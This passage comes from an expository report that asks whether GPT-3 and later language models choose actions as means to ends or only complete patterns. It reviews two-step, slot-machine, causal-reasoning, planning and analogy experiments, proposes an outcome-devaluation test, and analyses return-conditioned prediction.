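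A model-based player works out the value of each ship from the values of the planets:

value of ship X = 0.7 × value of planet X + 0.3 × value of planet Y

value of ship Y = 0.3 × value of planet X + 0.7 × value of planet Y

If the treasure raises her estimate for planet Y by 0.2, ship Y gains 0.14 and ship X only 0.06. A model-free player skips the planets and credits the treasure directly to the ship she boarded. The two strategies differ only after a detour:

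| Last trip | Result | Model-free player | Model-based player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the chosen planet | Treasure | Same ship | Same ship |
| Reached the chosen planet | Junk | Other ship | Other ship |
| Landed on the other planet | Treasure | Same ship | Other ship |
| Landed on the other planet | Junk | Other ship | Same ship |

(These are tendencies. A sensible player also remembers earlier trips and won't switch after every disappointment.)

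*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) points out that both strategies earn the same amount of treasure on average in its version of the task. The total therefore does not show which strategy produced it, just as Adams could not have told his habitual rats from his goal-directed ones by how well they fed themselves.

GPT-3's prompt contained the instructions and a list of its earlier trips, each with the ship it took, the planet it reached, the alien it traded with and the result. Because these examples were the model's own past choices rather than cases solved by the researchers, this was neither ordinary few-shot nor zero-shot prompting. The prompt also showed GPT-3 the results of its choices, which the 2020 tests did not.

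Binz and Schulz ran 200 games of 20 rounds, which gives 3,800 choices that follow an earlier trip. GPT-3 was less likely to board the same ship again after a detour than after an ordinary trip if it had found treasure, and more likely if it had found junk. A purely model-free player would show neither difference, so Binz and Schulz concluded that GPT-3 had used a model-based approach. People usually mix the two strategies.

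The differences were modest. If 30% of trips were detours, Binz and Schulz's test statistics imply that the first difference was at most about 15 percentage points and the second at most about 6. The first is far too large to be due to chance, while the evidence for the second is only moderately convincing (p = 0.023). When they repeated the experiment with a musician who travels between mountains on a magic carpet, the first effect appeared again, but the second was no longer statistically significant.

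Coda-Forno and colleagues later gave the task to 35 language models, including text-davinci-003. Larger models were more model-based, and GPT-4 was significantly more so than people. When five of the later models were asked to reason in writing before choosing, breaking the problem into steps raised their average score for model-based choice by 65%, and first identifying the relevant principles raised it by 119%. Written reasoning seems to help models work out an action's consequences, much as it helped text-davinci-002 with word problems.

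### Could familiar text explain it?

A program generated the prompts, so GPT-3 could not have memorised the particular sequences of trips. Binz and Schulz also argue that nobody could beat chance in such tasks without using the record in the prompt, because nothing else indicates which alien is currently generous. This is a good argument against the view that demonstrations only help a model recognise a task it already knows, but a model can use new information without choosing means to an end.

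The most serious problem is that the ships and the planets have the same names. A player who wants to get back to planet Y has to ask for "planet Y", so she hardly needs to know that choosing a ship leads to a planet. Stories in which people return to where they found something valuable are common in ordinary text. If GPT-3 had picked up only that "planet Y" and "treasures" now go together, it would have tended to answer "planet Y" without using the 70% and 30% probabilities.

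GPT-3's choices after a detour depended on whether it had found treasure or junk, even in the magic-carpet version, where the effect after junk was too weak to be significant. This rules out an even simpler explanation, that GPT-3 named whichever planet it had just landed on because language models tend to repeat recent words. In that case it would have switched ships after a detour whatever it had found. We still don't know whether GPT-3 represented the route to the outcome.

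One could test whether GPT-3 had only linked planets with treasure by giving the ships names unrelated to the planets, such as the red ship and the green ship, and changing halfway through which ship usually goes where. A model that had learned only that link would have no basis for choosing a ship. Another possibility, discussed in the next section, is that GPT-3 continued the record as a successful player would have.

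### Trying something in order to learn

Binz and Schulz also gave GPT-3 a game with two slot machines. The rules dictated the first four plays. After that, the player had either one or six free choices, and knew how many. The researchers measured regret, the average amount a player loses by not choosing the better machine. GPT-3's regret was 2.72, lower than the human players' 3.24. GPT-3 did better because it made good early choices, but people improved more within each game.

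GPT-3 appears to succeed at this task, but its choices show a gap in what psychologists call directed exploration, which is choosing an option in order to learn about it. Suppose machine F has paid about 40 dollars on each of three plays, and machine J paid 38 dollars on its only play. With one choice left, F is the better bet. With six left, it makes sense to try J once, because if J turns out to pay more, the player can use it for the remaining five. Trying J is clearly a means to an end, since the player accepts a probably smaller payment now for information that is useful only later.

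People explore more in this way when they have more choices left. For GPT-3, the number of remaining choices had no detectable effect on how often it tried the less familiar machine, or on how often it chose the machine with the lower average, which is a cruder way to explore. In the 2022 preprint of the study, Binz and Schulz also report a strong bias towards whichever machine had appeared more often in the record, even without a good reason to choose it. They suspect that this comes partly from next-word training, because a phrase that has just occurred in a text is likely to occur again. People have a similar bias in many situations, but they seem to overcome it in this game.

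The result was fairly stable across the 12 versions of the prompt that Binz and Schulz tried, which had different currencies, labels and cover stories. GPT-3 beat human players in 11 of them and never explored more when it had more time. When the story was about investing in funds instead of playing in a casino, it leaned even more towards the option it had seen more often. Binz and Schulz suggest it may have been more cautious because investments are serious. That could be a sensible response to higher stakes, or GPT-3 could have been imitating the cautious advice that is common in text about investing.

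Coda-Forno and colleagues found that most of the well-known models of 2023 and early 2024 also scored above people while exploring very little. A model can clearly score well in this game without treating any play as a step towards a better one. GPT-3's lack of exploration is stronger evidence against means-end behaviour than the two-step result is for it, because here the useful step differs from the immediately rewarding one, and GPT-3 chose as if only the immediate reward mattered.

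### Causes and reworded puzzles

Choosing a means to an end requires knowing what an action would cause, which is different from knowing which things usually occur together. Binz and Schulz tested GPT-3 on this difference with a story about wine casks. The prompt listed which of three substances, A, B and C, were present in each of 20 casks. One version added that A causes both B and C, and the other that B causes A, which causes C. GPT-3 then had to predict how many of 20 new casks would contain C, either after someone had found B in them or after someone had added B by hand.

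If A causes both B and C, finding B suggests that A is present, and so probably C too, but adding B by hand does nothing for C. If B causes A and A causes C, adding B is a good way to get C. In this chain, C should be equally likely whether someone found B or added it, and people judge this correctly.

GPT-3's answers for the first version were mostly correct, although it failed to lower its estimate when B was missing. But it gave the same answers for the second version, where they were wrong, since GPT-3 treated an effective means as if it were useless. It had apparently not used the statement about what causes what, and Binz and Schulz think its success in the first version was probably accidental.

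In the story puzzles that psychologists call vignettes, GPT-3 seemed to understand causes much better. For example, it correctly worked out whether a man who died after taking two pills would have survived without one of them. These were zero-shot questions, with no solved puzzles in the prompt. GPT-3 answered six of 12 vignettes correctly and made typically human mistakes on the other six. Many of the puzzles are famous, however, and small changes threw it off:

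| Puzzle | Change | GPT-3's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Which of the cards A, K, 4 and 7 must you turn over to test a rule about vowels and even numbers? | Same cards, listed as 4, 7, A and K | A and K (before the change: A and 7, which is correct) |
| 85% of a city's cabs are green and 15% blue. How likely is it that the cab in an accident was blue? | How likely is it that the cab was black? | 20% |
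| A bat costs $1.00 more than a ball. What does the ball cost? | The bat costs $1.00 more than the bat | $0.10, the usual wrong answer to the original |

The last example is a little unfair, since a person might well take the second "bat" for a typing error. The cards are a better test. Their order has nothing to do with which ones could break the rule, so an answer that changes with the order can't come from working out what each card would reveal. GPT-3 seems instead to have repeated the answer to the famous version.

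### Household plans

Ordinary chores require longer plans. In *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (2022), Wenlong Huang and colleagues asked GPT-3 and other models for step-by-step plans and ran them in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Despite the title, their prompt included an example plan for a different chore. *PlaSma* (2023), which compares its own models with their planner, describes it as one-shot GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters.

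The researchers measured whether a plan was executable, meaning that the simulator could carry out every step, and whether it was correct, meaning that people judged it would accomplish the chore. In an invented example, a reader would probably accept "walk to the kitchen, pour the milk, drink it" as a way to have a glass of milk, but the simulator cannot pour milk that nobody has taken out of the fridge. Another invented plan, "walk to the kitchen, open the fridge, close the fridge", is executable but does not accomplish the chore.

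On their own, the models mostly wrote plans that could not be executed. Smaller models seemed to do better on this measure, but Huang and colleagues found that most of the executable plans from these models ignored the requested chore and repeated the example. This is a clear case of pattern completion, and a test that checked only executability would have counted it as a success. Larger models rarely copied the example. Their plans were more varied and suited the chore better, but were executable less often.

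To make the plans run, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps that the simulator allows and used a second language model to replace each of GPT-3's steps with the one closest in meaning. Many more plans then ran, but correctness fell somewhat. The replacements were chosen by similarity of meaning, without checking whether each step made the next one possible, so the resulting plans could run partly because of the list.

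Correctness is also a rough measure. In PlaSma's comparison, judges considered only about two-thirds of the human-written plans correct, although all of them were executable. GPT-3 had evidently learned a lot about which steps belong to which chores, but that is different from making sure that each step is possible at its point in the plan. The difference is easier to see in a puzzle with simpler rules.

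### A block that is in the way

*Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) gives the rules of Blocksworld, an old planning puzzle about stacks of blocks on a table. The planner has four actions: pick up a block from the table, put down a block, stack a block on another, or unstack a block from another. She can hold only one block at a time and can't pick up or unstack a block that has something on top of it.

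Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues tested GPT-3 on block-stacking puzzles in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). The prompt was in ordinary English and contained one solved puzzle. In their first example, the solved puzzle starts with a blue block on an orange one, and the goal is to have the orange block on the blue one. The solution is to unstack the blue block, put it down, pick up the orange block and stack it on the blue one.

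In the new puzzle, red sits on blue and yellow sits on orange, and the goal is to have orange on red. The shortest plan has four steps:

| Step | Why it is possible | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unstack yellow from orange | Nothing is on yellow and the hand is empty | Clears orange |
| 2. Put yellow on the table | The hand is holding yellow | Frees the hand |
| 3. Pick up orange | Nothing is on orange and the hand is empty | Gets orange ready to stack |
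| 4. Stack orange on red | The hand is holding orange and nothing is on red | Reaches the goal |

The yellow block isn't part of the goal. The only reason to move it is that it sits on a block that is needed, just as the dead battery in Newell and Simon's story about the trip to nursery school matters only because the car is needed.

A plausible plan can fail here in several ways. "Pick up orange, stack it on red" fails at the first step because yellow is on top of orange. "Unstack yellow, pick up orange, stack it on red" fails at the second step because the hand is still holding yellow. A model that follows the demonstration closely might unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange and stack it on yellow. Every step of that plan is possible, but orange ends up on the wrong block, because in the demonstration orange had to go on the block that had been in the way.

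Valmeekam and colleagues used 600 puzzles in a 2023 follow-up with the same main title, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*. GPT-4 solved 210 without a demonstration and 206 with one, so the demonstration gave it no advantage. The researchers tested the original GPT-3 and its InstructGPT successor only with one demonstration, and both did far worse than GPT-4. *PlanBench* (2022), a benchmark from the same group, adds related tests, such as recognising the same goal in different words. Text-davinci-002 and GPT-4 did best when only the wording of the goal changed, but they failed most of the other tests.

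Valmeekam and colleagues also disguised the puzzles in a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which gives the actions misleading names, such as "attack" for picking up a block. The rules stay the same, so it works like the rewording test from the beginning of the report. With formal notation and one demonstration, GPT-4 solved 75 of the 600 ordinary puzzles and 17 of the disguised ones. GPT-3.5, the model behind the early ChatGPT, solved 12 ordinary puzzles and 1 disguised one.

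The pattern-completion reading predicts such a drop, but the names were also a real handicap. Most people would make more mistakes too if they had to remember that "attack" means "pick up", and they would still be able to plan. The low scores on ordinary puzzles are hard to excuse this way, but they show a lack of planning skill, not necessarily a lack of goals.

### Solving a problem by analogy

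Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported more impressive results in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave text-davinci-003 analogy problems without solved examples, and it matched or beat college students on most of them. Most of the problems ask for the missing piece of a pattern, but two involve choosing a means to an end.

One problem given to GPT-3 was a classic puzzle about a doctor who has to destroy a tumour with rays that would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. After reading a story about a general who splits up his army to attack a fortress from several sides, the model suggested aiming several weak rays at the tumour. The story and the puzzle have appeared together in psychology textbooks for decades, so the model had probably met the solution before. The other problem was to move gumballs from one bowl to another with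 a few household objects. The model wrote plans with many unnecessary steps and no workable way of moving the gumballs.

The published dispute is about a different part of the study, in which the model had to change one string of letters in the same way as another. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and later Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, rewrote these problems with the alphabet in an unfamiliar order. The GPT models did much worse, while people in Lewis and Mitchell's study still did well. Webb and colleagues replied that the new versions also require counting positions in a list, which language models are bad at, and that GPT-4 could solve them when it could run code to do the counting. If they are right, the failures on altered alphabets are weak evidence about analogy. The gumball failure is more direct evidence about means-end reasoning, and an unfamiliar alphabet can't explain it.

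### What later models can do

The planning results above no longer describe language models in general. The change began with models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8% of 600 ordinary Blocksworld puzzles without a demonstration. It solved only 41.6% of the disguised puzzles with one demonstration, and 37.3% with no demonstration when the names were random.

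*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) reports a much harder test, and the researchers have since added models from 2026. They generated 360 new tasks in eight areas, including Blocksworld puzzles with up to 477 blocks, whereas PlanBench stops at five. Each prompt had two solved examples from other areas, so the models could not copy the shape of the answer. A separate program checked every plan. For the disguised version, the researchers replaced all names with random strings.

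| Solver | Tasks solved, ordinary names | Tasks solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planning program | 234 | 234 |

The number of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro solved fell by less than 6% when the names were removed. Its written reasoning shows that it often still recognised the puzzle. For example, it identified Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes, from the rules alone. It recognised the puzzles in four of the eight areas and never in the other four. But it solved seven fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it recognised the puzzle and from 141 to 134 where it didn't. So memory of familiar puzzles can't be the main reason for its success.

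Other recent results agree. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), Gemini 3 Flash solved an average of about 97% of tasks across four PlanBench sets, including Mystery Blocksworld, without an additional planning system. GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6%, but its scores varied widely between sets. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that even QwQ-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, does very well on both the ordinary and the disguised puzzles. It typically writes 15,000 to 20,000 tokens of reasoning before answering a disguised puzzle, many more than for an ordinary one.

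Current models can produce long plans in which each step makes the next one possible, even when there are no familiar words to guide them. That answers one objection to GPT-3, but some steps in these plans are not needed for the particular puzzle. Corrêa and colleagues note that in Blocksworld, Gemini often moves all the blocks to the table and builds the goal from scratch, even when part of the tower is already right. This resembles a reliable routine more than a search for the steps that matter. But the instructions allowed any valid plan, so unnecessary steps carried no penalty, and a person in a hurry might do the same. A test that penalised each step could show whether the routine disappears.

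All these later models have had further training, so their scores are not evidence that the original GPT-3 could have planned with the right prompt.

### The devaluation test nobody ran

None of these experiments makes an outcome unwanted and then checks whether the model stops doing what used to produce it. The two-step task comes closest, because when a detour leads to treasure, the player learns that a planet has become valuable without having chosen the ship that usually goes there. But the player sees new results after every round, unlike in Adams and Dickinson's final test.

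Nobody seems to have published an outcome-devaluation test of the original GPT-3. It would have been easy to run. The earlier prompt about the drinks machine needs only made-up foods and a matching control prompt. The first of the two prompts might have looked like this:

```
A machine has two levers. Mira is hungry every morning.
Monday: Mira pulled the blue lever, got a dax and ate it.
Tuesday: Mira pulled the blue lever, got a dax and ate it.
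Wednesday: Mira pulled the green lever, got a wug and ate it.
Thursday: Mira pulled the blue lever, got a dax and ate it.
On Thursday evening a neighbour gave Mira a dax. It made
her sick, and now she can't stand them.
Friday: Mira pulled the
```

The pattern favours "blue". So does word association, because the sentence about the neighbour mentions the dax, and the dax has only ever appeared next to the blue lever. A second prompt would be identical except that the neighbour gives Mira a wug. The measure is the difference between the two:

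D = P("blue" | the wug made her sick) − P("blue" | the dax made her sick)

If GPT-3 only continued the record, D would be about zero, or negative if word association played a part. D would be positive if the answer depended on what Mira wants. For example, if the two probabilities were 0.85 and 0.60 (invented numbers), D would be 0.25. "Blue" would still be the more likely answer both times, so a researcher who recorded only the answers would see no effect. Researchers could read such probabilities from OpenAI's API while the model was available.

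They would also have to swap the colours of the levers and the names of the foods in half of the prompts, in case the model is biased towards one of the words. They could lengthen the record from four mornings to forty, to imitate the extra practice of Adams's habitual rats. If D shrank as the record grew, GPT-3 would have something like a habit, although the cause would presumably be repeated text rather than practice.

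A positive D would still leave a question about how the model links levers and foods. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that an animal can pass a devaluation test without planning in the full sense. It might have stored a summary of what each action usually leads to and combined that with what it now wants. Such an animal adjusts at once when a food turns bad but not when the levers change places, because its summary is then out of date. One more sentence in the prompt, that the owner of the machine has switched the foods overnight, would test for this. The right answers are then:

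| | Foods as before | Foods switched |
|---|---|---|
| The dax made her sick | Green | Blue |
| The wug made her sick | Blue | Green |

A model that always continues the pattern answers "blue" in all four cells. A model that answers according to what Mira wants but ignores the switch is right in the first column and wrong in the second. Both get half the answers right, so the total score would again not distinguish them.

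Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, propose an outcome-devaluation experiment for present-day AI agents. They distinguish between changing a model's state by describing something to it and changing it through the consequences of its own actions. GPT-3 would only have read about somebody becoming ill, while Adams and Dickinson's rats became ill themselves. The argument also applies to the prompt about Mira, which has the same weaknesses as the one about the drinks machine.

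When a text brings about the change, they suggest checking for this by asking other models to predict how someone who had read the same text would respond. If those models predict the observed change, it can't show whether the model is in a new state or is continuing the text. Any competent model would predict that Mira avoids the dax, so a positive D would fail this check. It would still show that GPT-3 could combine a want with a fact about a lever, which is more than any of the 2020 tests showed.

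A closer copy of the rat experiment would let an agent earn two kinds of token, each with a different tool. Later, in a separate task, the agent would discover without being told that one kind no longer buys anything. The researchers would then return the tools, withhold all tokens and count how often the agent used each tool. The original GPT-3 is no longer available, so the nearest substitute is a base model with public weights, but few of those can use tools reliably without further training.

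## Predicting a successful action and choosing it as a means

Pattern completion and acting for a goal can be compatible, although the prompt about Mira contrasts them. If every line of a record begins with a score, a line that begins with a high score will probably continue with an action that usually goes with high scores.

### Patterns that include rewards

Mirchandani, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as General Pattern Machines*, tested how well language models complete patterns that have little to do with language. Most of their models were instruction-tuned members of the GPT-3 family, not the original GPT-3. They looked at these abilities:

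- **Sequence transformation:** the model applies the change shown in some examples to a new input. If "4 9 1" becomes "9 4" and "7 2 6" becomes "2 7", then "3 8 5" should become "8 3".
- **Sequence completion:** the model continues a single series, such as the heights of a wave.
- **Sequence improvement:** the model sees several attempts at a task and has to write a better one.

To test transformation, the researchers used 800 puzzles from ARC, a benchmark that involves working out how grids of symbols change. Text-davinci-003 solved 85 and text-davinci-001 solved 11. Some of the puzzles might have been in the training text, so the researchers also replaced the digits in the grids with random tokens such as "offence" and "Chromebook". Text-davinci-003 then solved 43.6 puzzles on average. On simpler puzzles generated by a program for the study, its accuracy fell from 75% to 58% with random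 tokens. So familiar symbols helped, but the model could often succeed without them.

In the completion task, a person guided a robot arm through sweeping a table, and the models continued the series of arm positions. Sweeping has a purpose, but the prompt contained only positions, so a model would have continued them in the same way if the table had been clean.

Sequence improvement comes closer to choosing a means. In one task, a robot arm had to bring a marker to a cup. The researchers took a trajectory (a series of positions) that ended at the cup and made shorter versions that stopped 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the way there. They put a reward in front of each, which was higher the closer the arm got. Here is a simplified version, made up for illustration, in which the arm moves along a line:

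```
20: 0 1 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2 2
40: 0 1 2 3 4 4 4 4 4 4 4
60: 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 6 6 6 6
80: 0 1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8 8 8
100: 0
```

The natural continuation counts up to 10, where the cup is. The prompt doesn't mention the cup, so a model that continues the pattern moves the marker there without representing a cup.

In the real experiment, the best attempt in the prompt had a reward of about 90, and text-davinci-003 could to some extent write one that scored higher. As controls, Mirchandani and colleagues shuffled the attempts or left out the rewards. Performance varied with these changes, and they concluded that a clear pattern across the attempts was crucial. Shuffling doesn't change which positions earn the most, so a model that used the rewards to work out where to go would not need the attempts in order, although the order might help. A model that extends a visible trend does need them in order.

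A second task had a hidden goal on a nine-by-nine grid. The models could not immediately improve on 20 random attempts, so the researchers let them keep trying:

1. A program puts the best attempts so far in the prompt, sorted by reward.
2. It adds a target, which is the best reward so far plus up to 20 points.
3. The model writes the next attempt one action at a time and sees where each action leads.
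4. The program replaces the target with the reward the attempt really earned and adds the attempt to the record.

Text-davinci-003 consistently found the goal within 50 attempts, while the weaker models sometimes repeated mediocre attempts from the prompt. Later actions could depend on the results of earlier ones, unlike in the 2020 few-shot tests. But the program, rather than the model, sorted the attempts and repeatedly prompted it for more.

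Early experiments suggest that the models did not choose actions purely by their consequences. When an action was called "0", the models seemed to default to it, probably because that token was likely in itself, even though an action's name has no effect on its outcome. The researchers therefore numbered the actions from 1.

### Policy iteration through prompts

Brooks, Walls and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Can Implement Policy Iteration*, gave the program around the model a larger role. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Policy iteration estimates how much reward each action would lead to under the current policy, switches to the actions with the highest estimates, and repeats. The researchers used Codex without changing its weights:

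1. For each available action, Codex predicts the reward, the next state and whether the game ends, using similar cases from the record.
2. Codex predicts the next action by continuing recent games, then predicts what that action leads to, and so on until the imagined game ends.
3. The program adds up the predicted rewards, counting later ones for less, and takes the action with the highest total.
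4. The program adds the real result to the record.

In the simplest game, the player stands on one of eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and can move left, move right or "try goal". Trying ends the game and pays 1 at position 4 and nothing elsewhere. Suppose that the player is at position 2, that each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.8, and that Codex correctly predicts a direct route to position 4 after the first move. The totals are then:

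- move right: 0.8² = 0.64
- move left: 0.8⁴ = 0.41
- try goal: 0

The combination of Codex and the program is the clearest case of pattern completion and goal-directed behaviour in one system. Codex answers by predicting the next tokens, yet the player moves right because of where that leads. If someone changed the record so that trying at position 4 gave no reward, all the totals would drop to zero, and the program, which breaks ties at random, would no longer prefer moving right. The combined system would therefore pass a devaluation test, although Codex itself never compares the totals.

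Brooks and colleagues ran the method four times on each of six small games. Only the largest Codex model learned consistently, and the smaller models learned nothing beyond the simplest game. On the harder games, the researchers had to add hints to the prompt, such as how the player's position compared with the goal.

Another control removed the comparison of totals and had the model continue earlier successful games. The full method learned good policies in every game, but this control did not. In a game with two descending aliens, for instance, the full method first learned to shoot one alien and then built on this to shoot both, while the control had too few complete successes to imitate.

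*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) treats the method as an early design for language agents, made up of three models: one chooses actions, one predicts states and one predicts rewards. On this description, too, the goal-directedness comes from how the models work together.

### Return-conditioned prediction

The control that imitated successful games is a simple form of return-conditioned prediction. The return is the total reward from some point onwards. A return-conditioned predictor estimates

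P(action | state, high return)

and then takes a likely action. In other words, it asks what somebody in this situation probably did, given that things went well afterwards.

In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) trained a GPT-style network on recorded games and simulated robot movements. At each step, it learned to predict the next action from the return (the total reward still to come), the state and the earlier actions. To use the network, one enters a desired return, and the network predicts an action. A program then subtracts each reward from the target as it comes in. The "100:" in Mirchandani and colleagues' prompt also sets a desired return, but without any special training.

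Decision Transformer often did as well as methods that estimate the value of each action. On three simulated walking robots, it averaged 74.7 on a scale where 100 is expert performance, compared with 63.9 for Conservative Q-Learning, a leading method of that kind. But it did much worse on the video game Qbert, where it scored 15.4 compared with 104.2 for Conservative Q-Learning.

Bayes' rule explains when the method works. Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, write the prediction as

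P(action | state, return) = P(action | state) × P(return | state, action) / P(return | state)

The first factor is how common the action is in the record. The rest makes an action more likely if the desired return often follows it. Suppose that action A always pays 5 and action B always pays 10, but people in the record chose A 90% of the time. For a return of 10, the probability of B is

(0.1 × 1) / (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) = 1

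The predictor always chooses B, although a simple imitator would choose A nine times out of ten. In a less trivial case, Chen and colleagues trained a model only on random walks through a graph, with a penalty for each step before the goal. When they asked the model for the highest possible return, it produced the shortest routes.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the method finds the best policy if actions have fixed results, the target is the best achievable return, and the record contains cases that reached that return from every starting point. The last condition can be hard to meet. If people in a record take the right step half the time, a perfect run of 20 steps occurs about once in a million attempts. The data needed can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the task, even when actions have fixed results.

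### When success depends on luck

Now suppose that action A always pays 5, while action B pays 10 one time in ten and otherwise nothing. Both are equally common in the record. For a return of 10, the probability of B is

(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

The predictor always takes B, because nobody ever got 10 by taking A. But B pays only 0.1 × 10 = 1 on average. Different targets give different results:

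| Returns that the predictor conditions on | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 10 | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Any return (plain imitation) | 50% | 50% | 3 |
| At least 5 | 91% | 9% | 4.6 |
| Exactly 5 | 100% | 0% | 5 |

Asking for the best result therefore does worse than imitating everyone, including the people who lost. The prediction is correct, since the people who ended up with 10 did take B, but using it as advice is a mistake.

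More data wouldn't help, as Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) show with a similar gamble in *You Can't Count on Luck*. One action always gives a reward of 1, while another gives 1 half the time but loses enough otherwise to average −2.5. In the record, a third of the people who received 1 had taken the gamble. A predictor conditioned on a reward of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and averages −0.17, however many cases it has seen.

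Paster and colleagues also prove, more generally, that a target is reliably achievable only if looking just at the cases that reached it doesn't change how the world seems to respond to actions. A return of 10 doesn't meet this condition, because B seems to produce it every time in the cases that reached 10 but really does so one time in ten. A return of 5 does, since A really produces it every time.

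Small amounts of randomness can be enough to cause trouble. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that the difference between the target and the average result is at most

ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

where ε is the largest chance of an unexpected result at any step, α is the share of cases that reached the target, and H is the number of steps. (The formula assumes that no step pays more than 1.) In the gamble, ε is 0.1, α is 0.05 and H is 1, so the limit is 2.2, more than the largest possible payoff. A lucky success is rare precisely because luck is rare, so a small ε comes with a small α, and the guarantee becomes useless.

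A better target solves the problem in the table, but this doesn't work in every case. Suppose a good action returns 1 with probability 90% and a bad one with probability 10%, and people took the bad action 90% of the time. With a target of 1, the good action gets a weight of 0.1 × 0.9 and the bad one gets 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so the predictor picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always taking the good action would average 0.9. The only other return in the record is 0, and using it as the target gives an even lower average.

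Experiments with trained models confirmed the problem. In Paster and colleagues' gamble, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while Conservative Q-Learning got the maximum of 1. On a simplified version of the number puzzle 2048, where a win paid 1, Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and did no better with 20 times as much data. Many standard tests have not revealed this weakness because their games involve little or no chance.

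### Separating skill from luck

Paster and colleagues propose a repair called ESPER. It sorts the recorded cases into groups that reflect what the player did but contain no information about luck. It then labels each case with its group's average return and trains a predictor on these labels. In the gamble, everyone who took A would be in one group, with an average of 5, and everyone who took B would be in another, with an average of 1. The highest label is now 5, and the predictor outputs A when given that label. ESPER got the maximum in Paster and colleagues' gamble and 0.81 on 2048. However, it has to learn how the environment behaves, which may be difficult in complicated settings.

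*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) proposes conditioning only on what the player controls. It reports better results than ordinary return-conditioning when chance plays a large part, but it does not solve the problem called stitching. Suppose a record shows some people walking from home to the station and then going to work, and others arriving at the station by taxi and then going to the beach. Nobody in the record went from home to the beach, but a planner can join the first half of one trip to the second half of the other. Brandfonbrener and colleagues show that return-conditioned prediction cannot do this in general, even with unlimited data, because it learns from the total reward for a whole trip. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, still calls stitching the central limitation of Decision Transformers, although it covers newer versions designed to address it.

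Stitching matters for means-end behaviour because Adams and Dickinson's rats also had to combine things they had learned separately. ESPER, by contrast, would keep recommending A even if the coins from A turned out to be fake, at least until someone changed the labels and retrained it. It would choose well on average, but its choices would be much like those of a rat acting from habit.

### Success in GPT-3's training text

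GPT-3's training text did not have a return in front of each line, but it often reveals how things turned out. *RvS* (2021) uses one framework for predictors that condition on a score and those that condition on reaching a goal. The locked-door prompt from the beginning of this report resembles conditioning on a goal. GPT-3 might assign a high probability to "find the key" because people who got through locked doors had usually found a key first. This is pattern completion, but the pattern includes which actions came before success.

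Predicting a successful action could also explain some of GPT-3's better results. In the two-step task, GPT-3 might have continued the record as a successful player would, by going back to the planet with the treasure. Few-shot prompts might work similarly, since 50 correct sums in a row make another correct sum likely. But in Min and colleagues' experiments, random labels reduced performance only slightly, so models probably didn't rely much on the demonstrations being correct.

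If GPT-3 chose actions by predicting what a successful person had done, it should sometimes have chosen actions that rarely succeed. A story that begins "Ann became a millionaire overnight. The day before, she had" might well continue with "bought a lottery ticket". That is a good prediction because people who become millionaires overnight have often won the lottery, but buying a ticket is a poor way to try to get rich because very few tickets win a large prize.

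Since completing a pattern can reach a goal, the useful question is how a system's choices change when the outcomes, their probabilities or their value change. The gamble with A and B gives a simple test. Suppose that a prompt contains the record of payoffs and asks for the next choice. One system picks whatever came before a 10-coin win, and the other wants as many coins as possible on average:

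| Situation | Repeats what came before a win of 10 | Wants the highest average |
|---|---|---|
| B pays 10 one time in ten | B | A (5 against 1) |
| B pays 10 six times in ten | B | B (6 against 5) |
| B pays 10 six times in ten, but its coins are now worthless | B | A (5 against 0) |

The first row alone would not show that a system lacks a goal. Someone who needs 10 coins for the last bus home should choose B, because A never yields enough coins for the ticket. If the prompt adds that the fare has dropped to 5 coins, she should switch to A, while the system that repeats whichever choice came before a win of 10 would still choose B.

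## When task performance justifies attributing a goal

The traveller who needs a bus ticket changes her choice when the fare changes, which is good evidence that she wants the ticket. Without a comparable test of the original GPT-3, anyone who says that it had goals has to argue from the range of tasks it could do. Written out in full, the argument looks like this:

1. GPT-3 completes many different tasks that its context describes or demonstrates.
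2. It does so by fitting its output to the task, and not by reciting stored answers.
3. A system that completes varied tasks in this way chooses its outputs for what they lead to.
4. A system that chooses its outputs for what they lead to has goals.
5. Those goals are the system's own.

So GPT-3 pursues goals of its own.

GPT-3 completes varied tasks, with exceptions such as reversing words, and mostly fits its output to the task. It had not memorised its three-digit sums, and it could use a verb that Brown and colleagues had just invented. The experiments with random labels suggest that it often recognised a familiar task instead of learning a new one, but recognising the right task is also a way of fitting its output to the task.

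### From success to choice

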